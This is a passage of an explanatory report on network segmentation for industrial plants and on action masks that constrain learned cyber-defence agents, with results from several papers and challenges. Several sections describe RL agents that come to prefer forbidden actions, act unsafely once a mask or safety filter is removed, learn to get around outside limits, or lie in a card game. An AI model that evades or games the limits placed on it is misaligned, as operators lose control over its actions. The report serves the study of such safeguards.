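| Addresses and protocol | Any message from the office network |
| Type of command | A write from the historian, which only needs to read |
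| Data point and value | A temperature target of 160 °C from an operator screen |
| Earlier messages and the state of the process | A command to turn on the heater while the tank is empty |

Each row requires more knowledge than the one above it. To check values, someone at the plant must record the safe range for each setting and update it when the recipe changes. To check the state of the process, the firewall needs a reliable measurement of the liquid in the tank. CISA cautions that interpreting specific instructions or predicting their effect on the process takes a sophisticated understanding of how the system behaves.

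Firewalls can't inspect the contents of encrypted messages. ISAGCA's *Zero Trust Outcomes Using ISA/IEC 62443 Standards* (2024) suggests that controllers and field devices could use a secure protocol with its encryption turned off. The recipient can then detect tampering, but anyone on the network, including the firewall, can read the contents. This suits most plants, because a forged temperature reading does far more damage than a leaked one.

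Inspection can also miss harmful commands whose values are within the safe range. Malware on an operator screen could send the tank controller a target of 70 °C when the batch should be at 50 °C. If 70 °C is within the safe range, the firewall has no basis for blocking the command, even though it may ruin the batch.

### Rules about meaning on a railway

*Action-Based Security Rules for Railway Control Systems* (De Nicola and Soderi, 2026) proposes rules that examine messages in depth. It builds on TS 50701, a European specification that applies zones and conduits to railways, and divides a signaling system into seven zones. The design allows only eight of the 21 possible pairs of zones to communicate. Five of the eight conduits filter traffic. Two pass it without inspection because the signals they carry depend on steady timing or fast delivery. The last is a one-way path from beacons on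 the track to the train.

Before a message can change anything in the receiving zone, it must pass up to four tests: whether it comes from an authorized source, arrived unaltered, is recent, and makes sense in the current situation. Under one rule, a train applies a new movement authority, the electronic permission that sets how far it may go, only if the authority passes the first three tests and agrees with both the latest record of which tracks are occupied and the route the signaling system has approved.

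The four tests catch different problems. If an attacker records a genuine authority and resends it an hour later, it has the right source and is unaltered, but it is no longer recent. If an attacker takes over the control center and issues a new authority, the message may pass all three technical tests, but it fails the test of meaning if another train is on that stretch of track.

The test of meaning is much like a state-dependent permission mask, and its reliability depends on how accurate the record of train positions is.

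In De Nicola and Soderi's design, if a conduit can't confirm within a set time that a message is sound, the system ignores the message and switches to a restricted mode, for example with lower speeds. This suits railways, where slowing down is usually safe. It would be riskier in the small plant, where the ignored message could be an operator's command to turn off the heater.

De Nicola and Soderi evaluate the rules only qualitatively, going through the threats to each conduit and explaining which rule addresses them. They sketch two small models in a formal notation, but leave verifying the rules with software and comparing them with operating logs to future work. They didn't test the rules on a real or simulated railway. The rules assume that clocks agree and that authentication keys are safe. The paper doesn't measure how trains would run during a sustained attempt to jam or flood the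 links. It is a useful example of how to write such rules for a whole system, but it is still unknown how many attacks the rules would stop and how many legitimate messages they would delay.

### The zero-trust criticism

Some security specialists think many of these failures stem from trusting a device because of where it is on the network. They propose zero trust instead, an approach that ISAGCA traces to John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, in 2010. Under zero trust, being on the internal network gives a user or device no rights. Each request needs its own authorization, and designers assume that an attacker is already inside.

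CISA applies this criticism to industrial plants. It argues that defending the perimeter and trusting everything behind it is no longer enough, because someone can bridge an isolated network, misconfigure a subnet or write a rule that is too permissive. It tells owners not to buy equipment that relies on isolation alone for security. But it still ranks segmentation among the most effective protections plants have, and recommends adding finer boundaries inside existing zones.

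ISAGCA replies that zones and zero trust are compatible, but concedes much of the criticism. It acknowledges that many plants authorize a device to connect to the control system simply because it has a network path there. It maps zero trust's "protect surface" to a zone and a network flow to a conduit, and points out that the standard already has requirements for identity, least privilege and monitoring. It recommends the strictest checks for remote access, with a second factor for the user and proof of identity from the user's computer. For traffic between controllers on the plant floor, it asks at least for protection against tampering and leaves encryption to the risk assessment.

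Both organizations accept that a plant can't adopt zero trust in full. ISAGCA says continuous access verification may not be feasible there and that zero-trust checks must not impair essential functions. If the tank controller needed an authentication server to approve every command, operators couldn't turn off the heater if that server crashed. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable." It also considers digital signatures generally safer than full encryption, because an expired certificate need not halt operations if the messages are still readable.

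ISAGCA exists partly to promote the standard, and a table of matching terms can't show that plants follow both approaches. But ISAGCA's reply is convincing as a reading of the standard's text. The definition of a zone doesn't require its members to trust each other, and an owner who treats everything inside the firewall as safe is neglecting the requirements for authentication and use control.

The Polish attacks give the critics some support. At most of the wind and solar farms, the equipment behind the firewall had default passwords, so an attacker who controlled the firewall could take over nearly everything. At some sites, the operator's computer had a different administrator password, which the attacker failed to guess, and those computers survived. At a much larger heat and power plant attacked the same day, the attacker already had privileged accounts that allowed free movement across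 the company's systems. CERT Polska reports that security software there detected the attacker's data-wiping program and blocked the attack. In both cases, the network boundary failed and another protection limited the damage.

The remaining disagreement is about how close to the machinery such checks should be. Many old controllers can't perform them, and a check closer to the machinery can do more harm when it wrongly refuses a command.

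## How does an action mask work, and what does a policy learn behind it?

An action mask changes the calculation that picks an agent's command, whereas a firewall checks a command after a program has sent it. The agent learns with the mask in place, so it gets no practice with the actions the mask removes. In two sets of experiments, agents trained behind a mask did much worse once researchers removed or replaced it.

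### From scores to probabilities

The neural network in a typical policy doesn't produce probabilities directly. It gives each action a score, which can be any positive or negative number, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z(a) is the score of action a, then:

probability of a = exp(z(a)) / (sum of exp(z(b)) over all actions b)

Here exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. An action that scores 1 higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and one that scores 5 higher is about 148 times as likely.

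*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example in which a network assigns a score of 1 to each of four actions. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.25 each. If the third action is invalid, the program replaces the network's score for it with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying softmax. The exponential of that number is so small that a computer rounds it to zero, and the probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33.

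### Why the agent can still learn

Policy gradient methods train a policy by nudging its scores so that actions followed by a high reward become more likely. The gradient lists these nudges. With softmax, the nudge for the chosen action is 1 minus its probability, and the nudge for every other action is minus its probability. Training multiplies both by the reward that followed. In the example, the agent chooses the first action and receives a reward of 1:

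| | Action 1 (chosen) | Action 2 | Action 3 (invalid) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without the mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with the mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient with the mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The program replaces a masked action's score with the same constant whether the network produces a 1 or a 50, so the score has no effect and its gradient is zero.

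Huang and Ontañón conclude that the masked gradient is a valid policy gradient for the masked policy, meaning the network and the mask together. The policy gradient theorem, which justifies policy gradient methods, requires the action probabilities to change smoothly as the network's weights change. Masking meets this requirement because, in any given state, a mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are smooth. Training improves the two together, and the proof does not cover the network's scores on their own.

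Programmers can implement a mask incorrectly by masking the choice of action but computing the gradient from the unmasked probabilities. Huang and Ontañón also tested this "naive" version. It often scored well, but the policy changed far more sharply between updates, and on the largest map the agent needed 49% of its training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for a correct mask.

Training lowers the score of a permitted action that turns out badly, but it doesn't directly lower a masked action's score, because the gradient for that action is zero. As *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out, training therefore punishes valid actions with poor results more than invalid ones. The network can end up scoring an invalid action above a valid but poor one, which does no harm while the mask is in place.

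### Masks that only discourage

A soft mask lowers an action's score by a finite amount, so the action's probability is small but above zero. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, use a soft mask of −20 instead of minus infinity because a probability of exactly zero would make one of their training formulas infinite. This is reasonable for their purpose because the actions they mask mostly accomplish nothing, but it would be a poor way to enforce a prohibition.

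Suppose a program adds −20 to the score of a forbidden action. If the network scores the forbidden action and a permitted one equally, the forbidden action is exp(−20), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, times as likely as the permitted one. But if the network scores the forbidden action 15 points higher, the mask leaves a gap of only 5, and the ratio rises to exp(−5), about 0.7%. In a run of 50 steps with only these two actions and the same scores throughout, the agent would have about a 29% chance of taking the forbidden action at least once. (These figures are the present author's arithmetic from the softmax formula, not experimental results.)

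A 15-point lead is large enough that, without the mask, the agent would choose the forbidden action about three million times as often as the permitted one. But a limit on an agent is supposed to hold precisely when the network is badly wrong. If the program always picked the highest score, the soft mask would have no effect on its choice once the forbidden action's lead passed 20 points.

Huang and Ontañón avoid this problem by replacing the network's score, so the original has no effect. Even then, the mask is a hard limit only on what it covers. In their experiments, each action had eight parts, such as which unit to command and which direction to move it, and the mask covered two of them. The agent could still choose a valid unit and give it an impossible order.

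A learned defender's action may combine a device with an operation, such as "contain" on the tank controller. If the policy picks the two parts independently, separate masks can forbid every operation on the tank controller or forbid "contain" on every device, but they can't forbid only "contain" on the tank controller. To do that, the programmer would have to list every pair as its own action, or have the policy choose the device first and then mask the operations based on that device.

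### Strategy masking

Value-based agents learn to estimate the total future reward each action will bring, rather than a probability for each action, and they usually pick the action with the highest estimate. An ordinary action mask works for them too, since the program can pick the permitted action with the highest estimate.

Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, use "mask" differently. Their strategy mask is a list of weights, one for each part of the reward. The agent estimates each part separately, multiplies each estimate by its weight, and adds the results. A weight of 0 makes the agent disregard that part of the reward, and a negative weight turns it into a penalty.

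Keane and colleagues tested this on Coup, a card game in which players may claim to hold cards they don't have. The reward had four weighted parts: winning the game, catching an opponent's lie, getting away with a lie, and tricking an opponent into a false accusation. They trained an agent only on the reward for winning, then changed the weight on lying without further training and played 5,000 games at each setting. With a weight of 1, the agent lied in up to 70% of its actions and won less often. With negative weights, lying fell to nearly zero and the win rate hardly changed.

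This result is useful for adjusting an agent after training, but the weights don't remove any action. Suppose a lie has an estimated value of 6 for winning and 0.8 for lying, while the best honest move has 5 and 0.1. With a weight of −1 on lying, the totals are 5.2 and 4.9, so the agent still lies. With a weight of −2, they are 4.4 and 4.8, so it plays honestly. The guardrail fails if the agent has enough to gain from lying, and nobody knows in advance how large that gain could be.

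In Coup, an ordinary action mask could probably have ruled out lying, because a program can compare each claim with the cards in the agent's hand. Strategy masking seems more useful for behavior that designers can measure in the reward but can't easily express as a list of actions. Keane and colleagues say it is unclear how to extend the method to policy-based agents, whose scores go through softmax.

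### Masks compared with penalties

Before masks became common, developers often let the agent try invalid actions and gave it a negative reward each time. Huang and Ontañón compared this penalty with masking in a simplified strategy game, played on square maps with sides of 4, 10, 16 and 24, where the agent had to send a worker to collect resources and bring them back to base. At each step the agent first had to select a unit by its location. Usually 2 locations held a unit it could select, out of 16 on the smallest map and 576 on the largest.

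The experiments compared four strategies: a penalty for invalid actions (tested at four values from 0 to −1), a correct mask, the naive mask, and a correct mask that was removed after training.

| Map | Reward with a mask | Best reward with a penalty | Reward after removing the mask | Invalid unit selections per run after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 | 129 |
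| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 | 150 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map. On larger maps, the agent rarely found a valid sequence of actions that earned a reward, so it had almost nothing but penalties to learn from. A large penalty usually stopped the invalid actions, but it also discouraged the agent from exploring.

The last two columns are more relevant to safety. A run lasted at most 200 steps, so on the larger maps the agent wasted most of its steps when it ran without its mask. It still collected more than the agents that had trained with penalties, so it had learned something about the task. But it had not learned which units it could select, because the mask had always ruled out the others.

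The game and training method are simple by current standards, and the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Reboul and colleagues have since criticized penalties on theoretical grounds, calling them "fundamentally flawed" when nobody knows the mask in advance and the agent has to discover it. They argue that penalties mix a fixed fact, whether an action is permissible, with rewards that vary by chance. After one failed attempt, the agent knows that the action isn't allowed in that state and has no reason to try it again. A plant owner who forbids an action knows the rule from the start, so an agent shouldn't have to discover it by breaking it.

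Stappert and colleagues built masks from business rules of thumb and found that removing possible actions can also make a policy worse. In one test, however, a mask helped an agent keep a company's electricity use below a limit by turning off the air conditioning at most three times a day. Without a mask, the trained agent never succeeded in 100 test runs at any level of forecast error. With a mask that allowed "off" only when forecast demand was high, it succeeded every time with perfect forecasts and 34% of the time with the least accurate ones.

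In an inventory test, however, the mask enforced a rule for ordering stock that wasn't optimal when a lost sale cost no more than storing an item. With unpredictable delivery times, the average cost was 3.27 without a mask, and 3.56 and 3.79 with two versions of the mask. An agent can't learn that a rule is bad if the mask never lets it try anything else. When lost sales cost four times as much, the same rule was closer to optimal and both masks reduced costs.

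### How training without a mask suppresses useful actions

Zabounidis and colleagues identify "valid action suppression" as one cause of the failure of penalties on large maps. An agent learns that an action is useless in the states it has seen, then treats it as useless in a new state where it needs that action. This is separate from the more obvious explanation that most actions are invalid and the agent wastes its time on them.

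An agent is in a corridor that leads to a staircase. "Descend" does nothing in the corridor, so training lowers its score there. Because the network uses the same weights for every state and the staircase resembles the corridor, the score for "descend" falls at the staircase too. By the time the agent gets there, it hardly ever tries "descend", the one action that would help.

Their theorem concerns an action that is invalid in every state the agent has visited but valid in some state it hasn't reached. It has two conditions:

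- In every visited state, the invalid action is worth less than the best valid action by some margin.
- The network's internal features for the new state overlap with a weighted average of its features for the visited states.

The second condition is mild, because it fails only if the network represents the new state as almost unrelated to the others. If both conditions hold and all n actions start out equally likely, the action's probability in the new state is at most exp(−K)/n, where K is the total amount by which training has lowered the action's score there. For example, with 43 actions and a K of 5, the probability falls from 2.3% to at most 0.016%, or about one choice in 6,400.

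The proof has two steps. First, an update changes an action's score, on average, by the action's probability times its advantage, which is how much better the action does than the policy's average. An invalid action has a negative advantage by the first condition, so its score falls in the visited states, and by the second condition this lowers its score in the new state. Second, the updates add up to zero across all actions, so the other actions' scores must rise in total to balance the fall. The softmax denominator therefore can't shrink to compensate for the invalid action's lower score.

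This decline, which Zabounidis and colleagues describe as exponential, is exponential in K but may be slower than exponential over time. Each addition to K is proportional to the action's current probability in the visited states, so the additions shrink as the action becomes rarer there. The theorem also assumes that the network's features stay fixed, but in a real network they change during training.

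Many training methods give the agent a small bonus for staying unpredictable, which sets a minimum on the action's probability. But with settings from one of the experiments and a largest reward of only 1, that minimum is exp(−10,000), which is practically zero.

The experiments used Craftax (a survival game with 43 actions), a simpler version of it, and MiniHack Corridor-5 (a maze with 11 actions). In Craftax, only five to eight actions are typically valid at any moment. Without a mask, the policy's probability of choosing "descend" in states where it was valid fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, and it stayed under 1% for more than 100 million. With a mask, it remained at roughly 50% or more. In the maze, "open door" followed a similar pattern.

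Suppression did less long-run harm than one might expect from these figures. After a billion steps of Craftax, the largest of three network designs scored 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. The unmasked agents eventually reached enough staircases to relearn the action, so suppression mostly wasted training time, which is easy to add in a simulator.

### When someone replaces the mask

Zabounidis and colleagues also tested an agent without the correct mask it had trained with. In Craftax, its score fell from 45.6 to −0.9. The game subtracts 0.1 for each point of health lost, so an agent that lost nine points and achieved nothing would score −0.9.

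The agent that scored −0.9 was tested with a predicted mask in place of the original, not with masking switched off. An extra part of the network estimates whether each action is valid, and the program masks any action with an estimate of 0.5 or less. This agent had never trained that predictor, and the researchers attribute the collapse to this in an appendix. Its predicted mask therefore had no reliable connection to which actions were valid, and may have blocked useful actions as well as admitting useless ones. Huang and Ontañón's test, in which agents kept between 43% and 84% of their reward, is a better guide to the effect of simply removing a mask, though it comes from a different game.

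Other agents trained the predictor alongside the policy, using the correct mask as the answer key. The scores with the largest network design were:

| Training | Score with the correct mask | Score with the predicted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and a predictor that treats all actions alike | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and a predictor that concentrates on errors that would change the policy | 48.8 | 43.2 |

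The best predictor brought the agent back to about the level of an agent trained without a mask. It worked because it trained the network to distinguish states where an action was valid from states where it was not. With a mask alone, the network's internal features for the two kinds of state had a correlation of about 0.8, which the predictor reduced to about 0.4. An agent trained with only a mask also gave "descend" a probability of roughly 30% to 50% in states where it was invalid, before the mask removed it.

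A learned predictor can reasonably replace a validity mask, but it is a weak basis for a permission mask. Zabounidis and colleagues report an accuracy of 99%. If that applies to each action separately, the mask for a policy with 43 actions would contain an error about once every two or three steps. The predictor also shares most of its network with the policy, so if the network misrepresents the state of a plant, both the policy and the mask could be wrong at the same time.

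### Forbidden actions that pay

None of these experiments tested an agent that had to obey a prohibition that went against its interest, so any conclusion about permission masks is an inference. The most important difference is that the theorem's first condition, that an invalid action is worth less than the alternatives, may not hold for a forbidden action. Actions often have to be forbidden because the agent would gain more from them than from the alternatives.

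The small plant has a rule against containing the tank controller while the heater is on. In the simulator, breaking this rule may be the fastest way to end an attack, and the simulator may not model the danger the rule is meant to prevent. If so, the forbidden action has a positive advantage when the agent trains without the mask. Each update then tends to raise the action's score, and the shared weights can spread this preference to states the agent hasn't visited. The mechanism that suppresses "descend" in a game would reinforce the forbidden action here.

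Adding a hard mask after such training would still block the action, but it might leave a poor policy. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.90 to containing the tank controller, 0.06 to containing the engineering workstation and 0.04 to waiting. With the first option masked, the other two become 0.6 and 0.4. Training had little reason to refine the choice between them, because the agent almost always contained the controller instead. An agent trained with the mask would have had to learn what to do while an infected controller stayed in service.

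A policy trained with a mask comes to depend on it. Suppose the agent is allowed to contain the tank controller only when the heater is off, and training rewards it for doing so. The policy network's input is almost the same when the heater is on, so the action probably gets a high score then too, and nothing lowers that score because the mask sets its gradient to zero. If a software update drops the mask, or the heater's status signal fails and the mask wrongly allows the action, the agent may well take it. The risk is perhaps lower with a static mask, because the agent never earns a reward for an action that is always forbidden. But that action's score then depends mostly on the network's initial weights and what it learned about other actions.

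Robotics has come closer to testing this kind of dependence, because a robot can collide with something even when it isn't allowed to. Developers there often use a safety filter, which overrides unsafe actions much as a shield does. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of simulated robots behind such a filter. When they removed it, agents trained with one standard algorithm collided in 98% of test episodes. The filter had corrected every unsafe action the agents proposed, so they never experienced the consequences and learned to overvalue those actions.

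A mask avoids part of this problem, since an agent can't propose a masked action and so never gets credit for one. But Gadipudi and colleagues identify another cause that also applies to masks. A filter that prevents near-collisions also keeps them out of the training data. They generated such states artificially and trained the policy to copy what the filter would do in them. They also made it learn only from the safe actions that the robots had actually carried out. Policies trained this way had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter, using only what each robot could sense nearby. Similar training might work for an agent defending a plant, with the mask still enforcing the limits.

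An agent's dependence on a limit matters less if the limit is never removed. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may grow dependent on its filter, but doesn't treat this as a problem when the same filter stays on during use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes training robots to avoid actions that would trigger the filter, and calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this arrangement doesn't reduce long-run performance, provided the filter intervenes only when an action would leave the largest set of states in which safety can be maintained. Most industrial prohibitions are much less selective, so they may reduce performance, as in the inventory test.

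*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that how an agent responds to an outside limit on its actions also depends on its learning algorithm, with some algorithms ignoring the limit and others learning to get around it.

A device behind a firewall develops no such dependence. If someone removes the firewall in front of the tank controller, more machines can reach the controller, but it still runs the same program. People can come to depend on a firewall, as the default passwords behind the firewalls at the Polish wind and solar farms suggest. But an engineer can find and change a password, whereas a policy's dependence on its mask is spread across the weights of a neural network.

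This makes a permission mask harder to change than a firewall rule. If the owner of the small plant blocks one more type of message to the tank controller, an engineer needs to check that nothing essential used it. If the owner forbids or permits one more action for the defender, someone also has to test how the policy behaves under the new mask and perhaps train it again. A simple precaution would be to record the probability that the defender's neural network gives to forbidden actions before the mask removes them, because a defender that regularly gives a 90% probability to a forbidden action is safe only as long as its mask works.

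## What have masks done for learned cyber defenders?

Masks have helped learned defenders train faster and score higher in simulations. But the masks in these experiments remove actions that are impossible, pointless or out of order, and none blocks an action because of what it could do to a physical process. Wilson and colleagues came closest to an industrial plant in 2024, when they tested a mask on a simulated ship.

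### A defender for a ship

Wilson and colleagues trained defenders at three levels of difficulty. In the easy setting, every infected device raises an alert immediately, clean devices raise none, and every action works. In the medium setting, an infected device has a 90% chance of raising an alert at each step, a clean one has a 1% chance of raising a false alert, and one action in ten fails. The hard setting has the less reliable alerts and actions described earlier, and alerts about the earliest stages of an attack arrive two steps late.

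Each agent trained for 2.5 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy gradient method. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds. Some agents followed a curriculum that moved them from the easy setting to the medium and then the hard one.

For comparison, the researchers and a cybersecurity expert hand-wrote a defender that follows a fixed list of priorities. It first contains any alerting device connected to a critical one, then recovers critical devices that are offline, and then contains other alerting devices. After that, it eradicates infections and brings contained devices back into service.

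| Defender | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no mask | 0.977 | 0.104 | −2.791 |
| Learned, with mask | 0.977 | 0.816 | −0.743 |
| Learned, with curriculum | not tested | not tested | −0.569 |
| Learned, with both | not tested | not tested | 0.137 |
| Hand-written | 0.988 | 0.883 | −1.895 |

In the easy setting, the mask only saved time. The masked agent reached its best score within 100,000 steps, while the unmasked one needed about a million. In the harder settings, the mask also improved the final score. The curriculum did slightly better than the mask in the hard setting but took longer, and using both did best.

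The hand-written defender beat the masked agent in the easy and medium settings. It fell behind only in the hard setting, where false alerts are more common and its list does not separate them from real ones. If several devices of equal priority show alerts, it picks one at random. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the learned agents may have found a better way to choose.

In the easy setting, the unmasked agent won every run and scored 0.977. The best score in the hard setting was 0.137, which by that standard is far from a reliable defense.

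### What the five rules leave to the agent

The mask consists of five rules, which the researchers based on an expert's advice and kept deliberately simple:

| Condition | Actions removed | What the rule mainly encodes |
|---|---|---|
| An infectable device shows no alert | Contain, eradicate | Procedure: don't disturb a machine without evidence |
| An infectable device is already contained | Contain | Validity: the action would change nothing |
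| An infectable device is not contained | Eradicate, recover | Procedure: contain first |
| An action on an infectable device is in progress | All actions on that device | Validity: the device is busy |
| A critical device is online | Recover | Validity: there is nothing to bring back |

The third rule is procedural because a technician could delete malware from a machine that is still connected. Incident responders usually contain the machine first so that it can't infect others or be reinfected.

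In combination, the rules restrict the agent more than any one of them does. When no action is in progress, these are the choices left for an infectable device:

- If it is not contained and shows no alert, the agent can't do anything to it.
- If it is not contained and shows an alert, the agent can only contain it.
- If it is contained and shows an alert, the agent can eradicate or recover.
- If it is contained and shows no alert, the agent can only recover it.

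The agent therefore has at most two options for such a device, apart from leaving it alone. It mostly has to learn which device to treat first and when to wait. The mask and the hand-written defender contain much of the same expert knowledge, so the masked agent's lead in the hard setting probably comes from better timing and priorities.

The researchers tested the five rules only as a set, so the experiment can't show which rules mattered. The first rule probably removes the most actions, since clean devices rarely show alerts.

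None of the five rules is clearly a permission rule. If a machine showed an alert, the mask would let the defender cut it off even if the crew needed it while the ship was entering a harbor. The fifth rule comes closest, because on real equipment "recover" might restart a controller that is running normally, and the rule would then prevent damage as well as a wasted step. But that protection would be accidental, and the rule wouldn't prevent damage from the other actions.

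Wilson and colleagues leave safety-critical masks to future work. They warn that the masking conditions from training must also be present whenever someone uses the trained policy. On a ship, the defender's software would have to know at every step whether each device shows an alert, whether it is contained and whether an action on it is still running.

### Earlier defenders without a hard mask

Mern, Hatch and colleagues had earlier trained a defender for an industrial network in *Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems* (2021), but they restrained it with penalties. They simulated a plant with 25 workstations, three servers, five operator stations and 50 controllers. A run lasted up to 5,000 steps, each representing an hour. The attacker spread quietly through the workstations and servers, then tried to disrupt or destroy the controllers. The defender could scan machines,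 reboot them, reset passwords, reinstall software, move a workstation to a quarantine network, and reset or replace a controller.

They compared the learned defender with a playbook (a fixed set of responses to particular alerts), an expert rule based on the estimated state of each machine, and a partly random policy. Each faced 100 simulated attacks:

| Defender | Controllers offline at the end | Average disruption from its actions | Average machines compromised |
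|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Playbook | 0 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Expert rule | 5.6 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Partly random | 0 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The learned defender did best, but the partly random policy also kept every controller running, so this test mostly measured how much disruption each defender caused. The defenders differed more against a less cautious attacker, which left an average of 0.45 controllers offline under the playbook and none under the learned defender.

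The penalties only weakly discourage some actions. Resetting a controller carries a penalty of 0.02, which the reward formula multiplies by 0.1, so each reset lowers the reward by 0.002. A disrupted controller lowers it by 0.05 every hour. An agent that suspects trouble therefore has good reason to reset the controller, and the penalty is the same whether the process is idle or in the middle of a batch. Mern and colleagues chose the penalties with a small group of cybersecurity researchers to represent the trade-offs that operators face.

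Researchers next tried masks in a public competition. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a partnership between the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, runs the CAGE challenges, in which teams submit defenders for a simulated network. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) describes six entries that a team at Apple submitted to the second challenge. The team explored several ways to use action masking but settled on a model that kept every action available and learned an embedding, a compact numerical representation, during training.

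That model scored −72.26 and came ninth. A perfect defense would score zero. A similar model without the embedding scored −69.91 and came eighth, but the two models also had different training schedules, so the comparison provides little evidence about embeddings and none about hard masks. The team's best entry, which combined the votes of many models, scored −57.14 and came second.

*Beyond CAGE* better shows what happens when a defender is run on a network it didn't train on. Wolk and colleagues swapped the names and operating systems of two servers. The best entry's score fell from −57.14 to −172.3, because each number in its input described a particular machine and it had learned different behavior for each machine. A crude hand-written defender that only restored machines stayed within a few percent of its original score, which was much worse at −823.89.

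Another test used an attacker that sometimes wasted turns on machines it had already taken over. The simple baseline defenders did better against it than against the original attacker, but five of the six learned models did worse, by 11% to 65%.

A mask rule such as "eradicate only on contained devices" would still work after the servers were swapped because it refers to a device's condition. A static permission mask that lists devices by name would protect the wrong server until somebody corrected the list.

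### One defender for each part of the network

CAGE Challenge 4, which ran in 2024, has a layout that resembles industrial zones more closely. The setting is a fictional military base that coordinates drones. TTCP divides its network as follows:

| Part of the network | Security zones | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed network A | Restricted, operational | One per zone |
| Deployed network B | Restricted, operational | One per zone |
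| Headquarters | Public access, administration, office | One for all three |
| Contractor network | Drone control | None |

The attacker starts in the contractor network and can never lose its foothold there. It can also enter elsewhere when a simulated user opens a phishing email. The five defenders share one score and can exchange only very short messages. They can analyze a machine, set up a decoy service, remove malware, restore a machine to a known good state, or open and close traffic between zones.

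A run has 500 steps and three phases. Mission priorities and the rules for which zones should communicate change with the phase. During mission A, for example, operational zone A should be cut off from everything else. Each time a user in that zone can't work, the defenders lose 10 points, compared with 1 point in the first phase.

Each defender's list of actions covers only its own part of the network. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, by Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024), puts the size of each list at between 92 and 242 actions. The defender of operational zone A can't restore a server at headquarters, however highly its neural network scores that action. This works much like a static permission mask that follows zone boundaries, but TTCP gives a different reason for it: such a segmented network needs several defenders. *Exploring the Efficacy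 of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, by Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, similarly presents the challenge as a test of whether teams of agents can handle networks too large for one. Inside its own area, a defender can restore an essential server in the middle of a mission. It receives a penalty if users can't work, but nothing prevents the action.

### Learned and hand-written parts

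Hand-written methods had done well in these competitions. They took the top places in the third challenge, according to *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023). For the fourth, Singh and colleagues combined a hand-written rule with learned policies. They divided the job into investigating machines and recovering them, trained a separate policy for each task, and tried different ways of choosing between the two:

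| How the defender chooses between investigating and recovering | Mean score |
|---|---|
| A hand-written rule | −129.53 |
| A policy trained after the two task policies | −181.62 |
| A policy trained at the same time as the task policies | −237.61 |
| No division: one policy per defender picks every action | −179.8 |

Under the hand-written rule, the defender recovers a machine if there are signs of compromise, such as malicious files, and otherwise investigates. In effect this is a state-dependent mask on groups of actions, since it excludes every recovery action when the defender has no evidence of an attack. It is close to the first rule on the simulated ship. In a further comparison, 73% of this defender's recoveries were on infected machines, versus 27% for the undivided policies.

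The rule worked less well when the researchers added a third task, controlling traffic between zones. Blocking traffic also stops legitimate users, so no simple condition determines when the defender should do it. When there were no signs of compromise, the researchers had the rule choose traffic control a quarter of the time, and training became unstable. A learned choice among the three tasks worked better. A good hand-written restriction therefore depends on someone knowing which condition makes an action appropriate.

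### What happens when someone switches the mask off

The hierarchical defender also has an ordinary validity mask. Actions in CAGE 4 take time, up to five steps for a restoration, and the mask removes every option except "sleep" while an earlier action is still running. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) ran the released version of this defender with and without the mask on the same 100 simulated networks.

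Without the mask, the mean score fell from −136.43 to −282.41, even though the defenders carried out the same actions at every step in all 100 runs. The simulator discards any command sent to a busy defender, so the mask had only been removing commands that would not have been carried out. But the simulator also subtracts one point for every restoration command it receives, including those it discards. The unmasked defenders sent an average of 145.98 discarded restoration commands per run, which accounts for the entire drop in score.

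Agents in the strategy game wasted most of their steps without a mask, but a discarded command in CAGE 4 doesn't use up a turn, because the defender is already busy. The simulator enforces the same limit as the mask, so the limit held when the mask was removed. A permission mask would need a second enforcement point for the same reason. On real equipment, a busy device might queue a command sent during that time and carry it out later, so removing the mask could do more than lower a score.

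Rice and colleagues ran a similar test on KEEP, another leading defender, which skips a busy agent's turn instead of masking its actions. With this check turned off, KEEP scored 99.58 points lower, and the penalty for discarded restorations again explained nearly all of the drop.

They also trained KEEP from scratch with and without the check, using four pairs of runs, and then scored both versions with the check on:

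| Training updates | Mean score, trained with the check | Mean score, trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2,210.5 | −997.7 |
| 200 | −718.2 | −863.7 |
| 400 | −457.8 | −707.6 |

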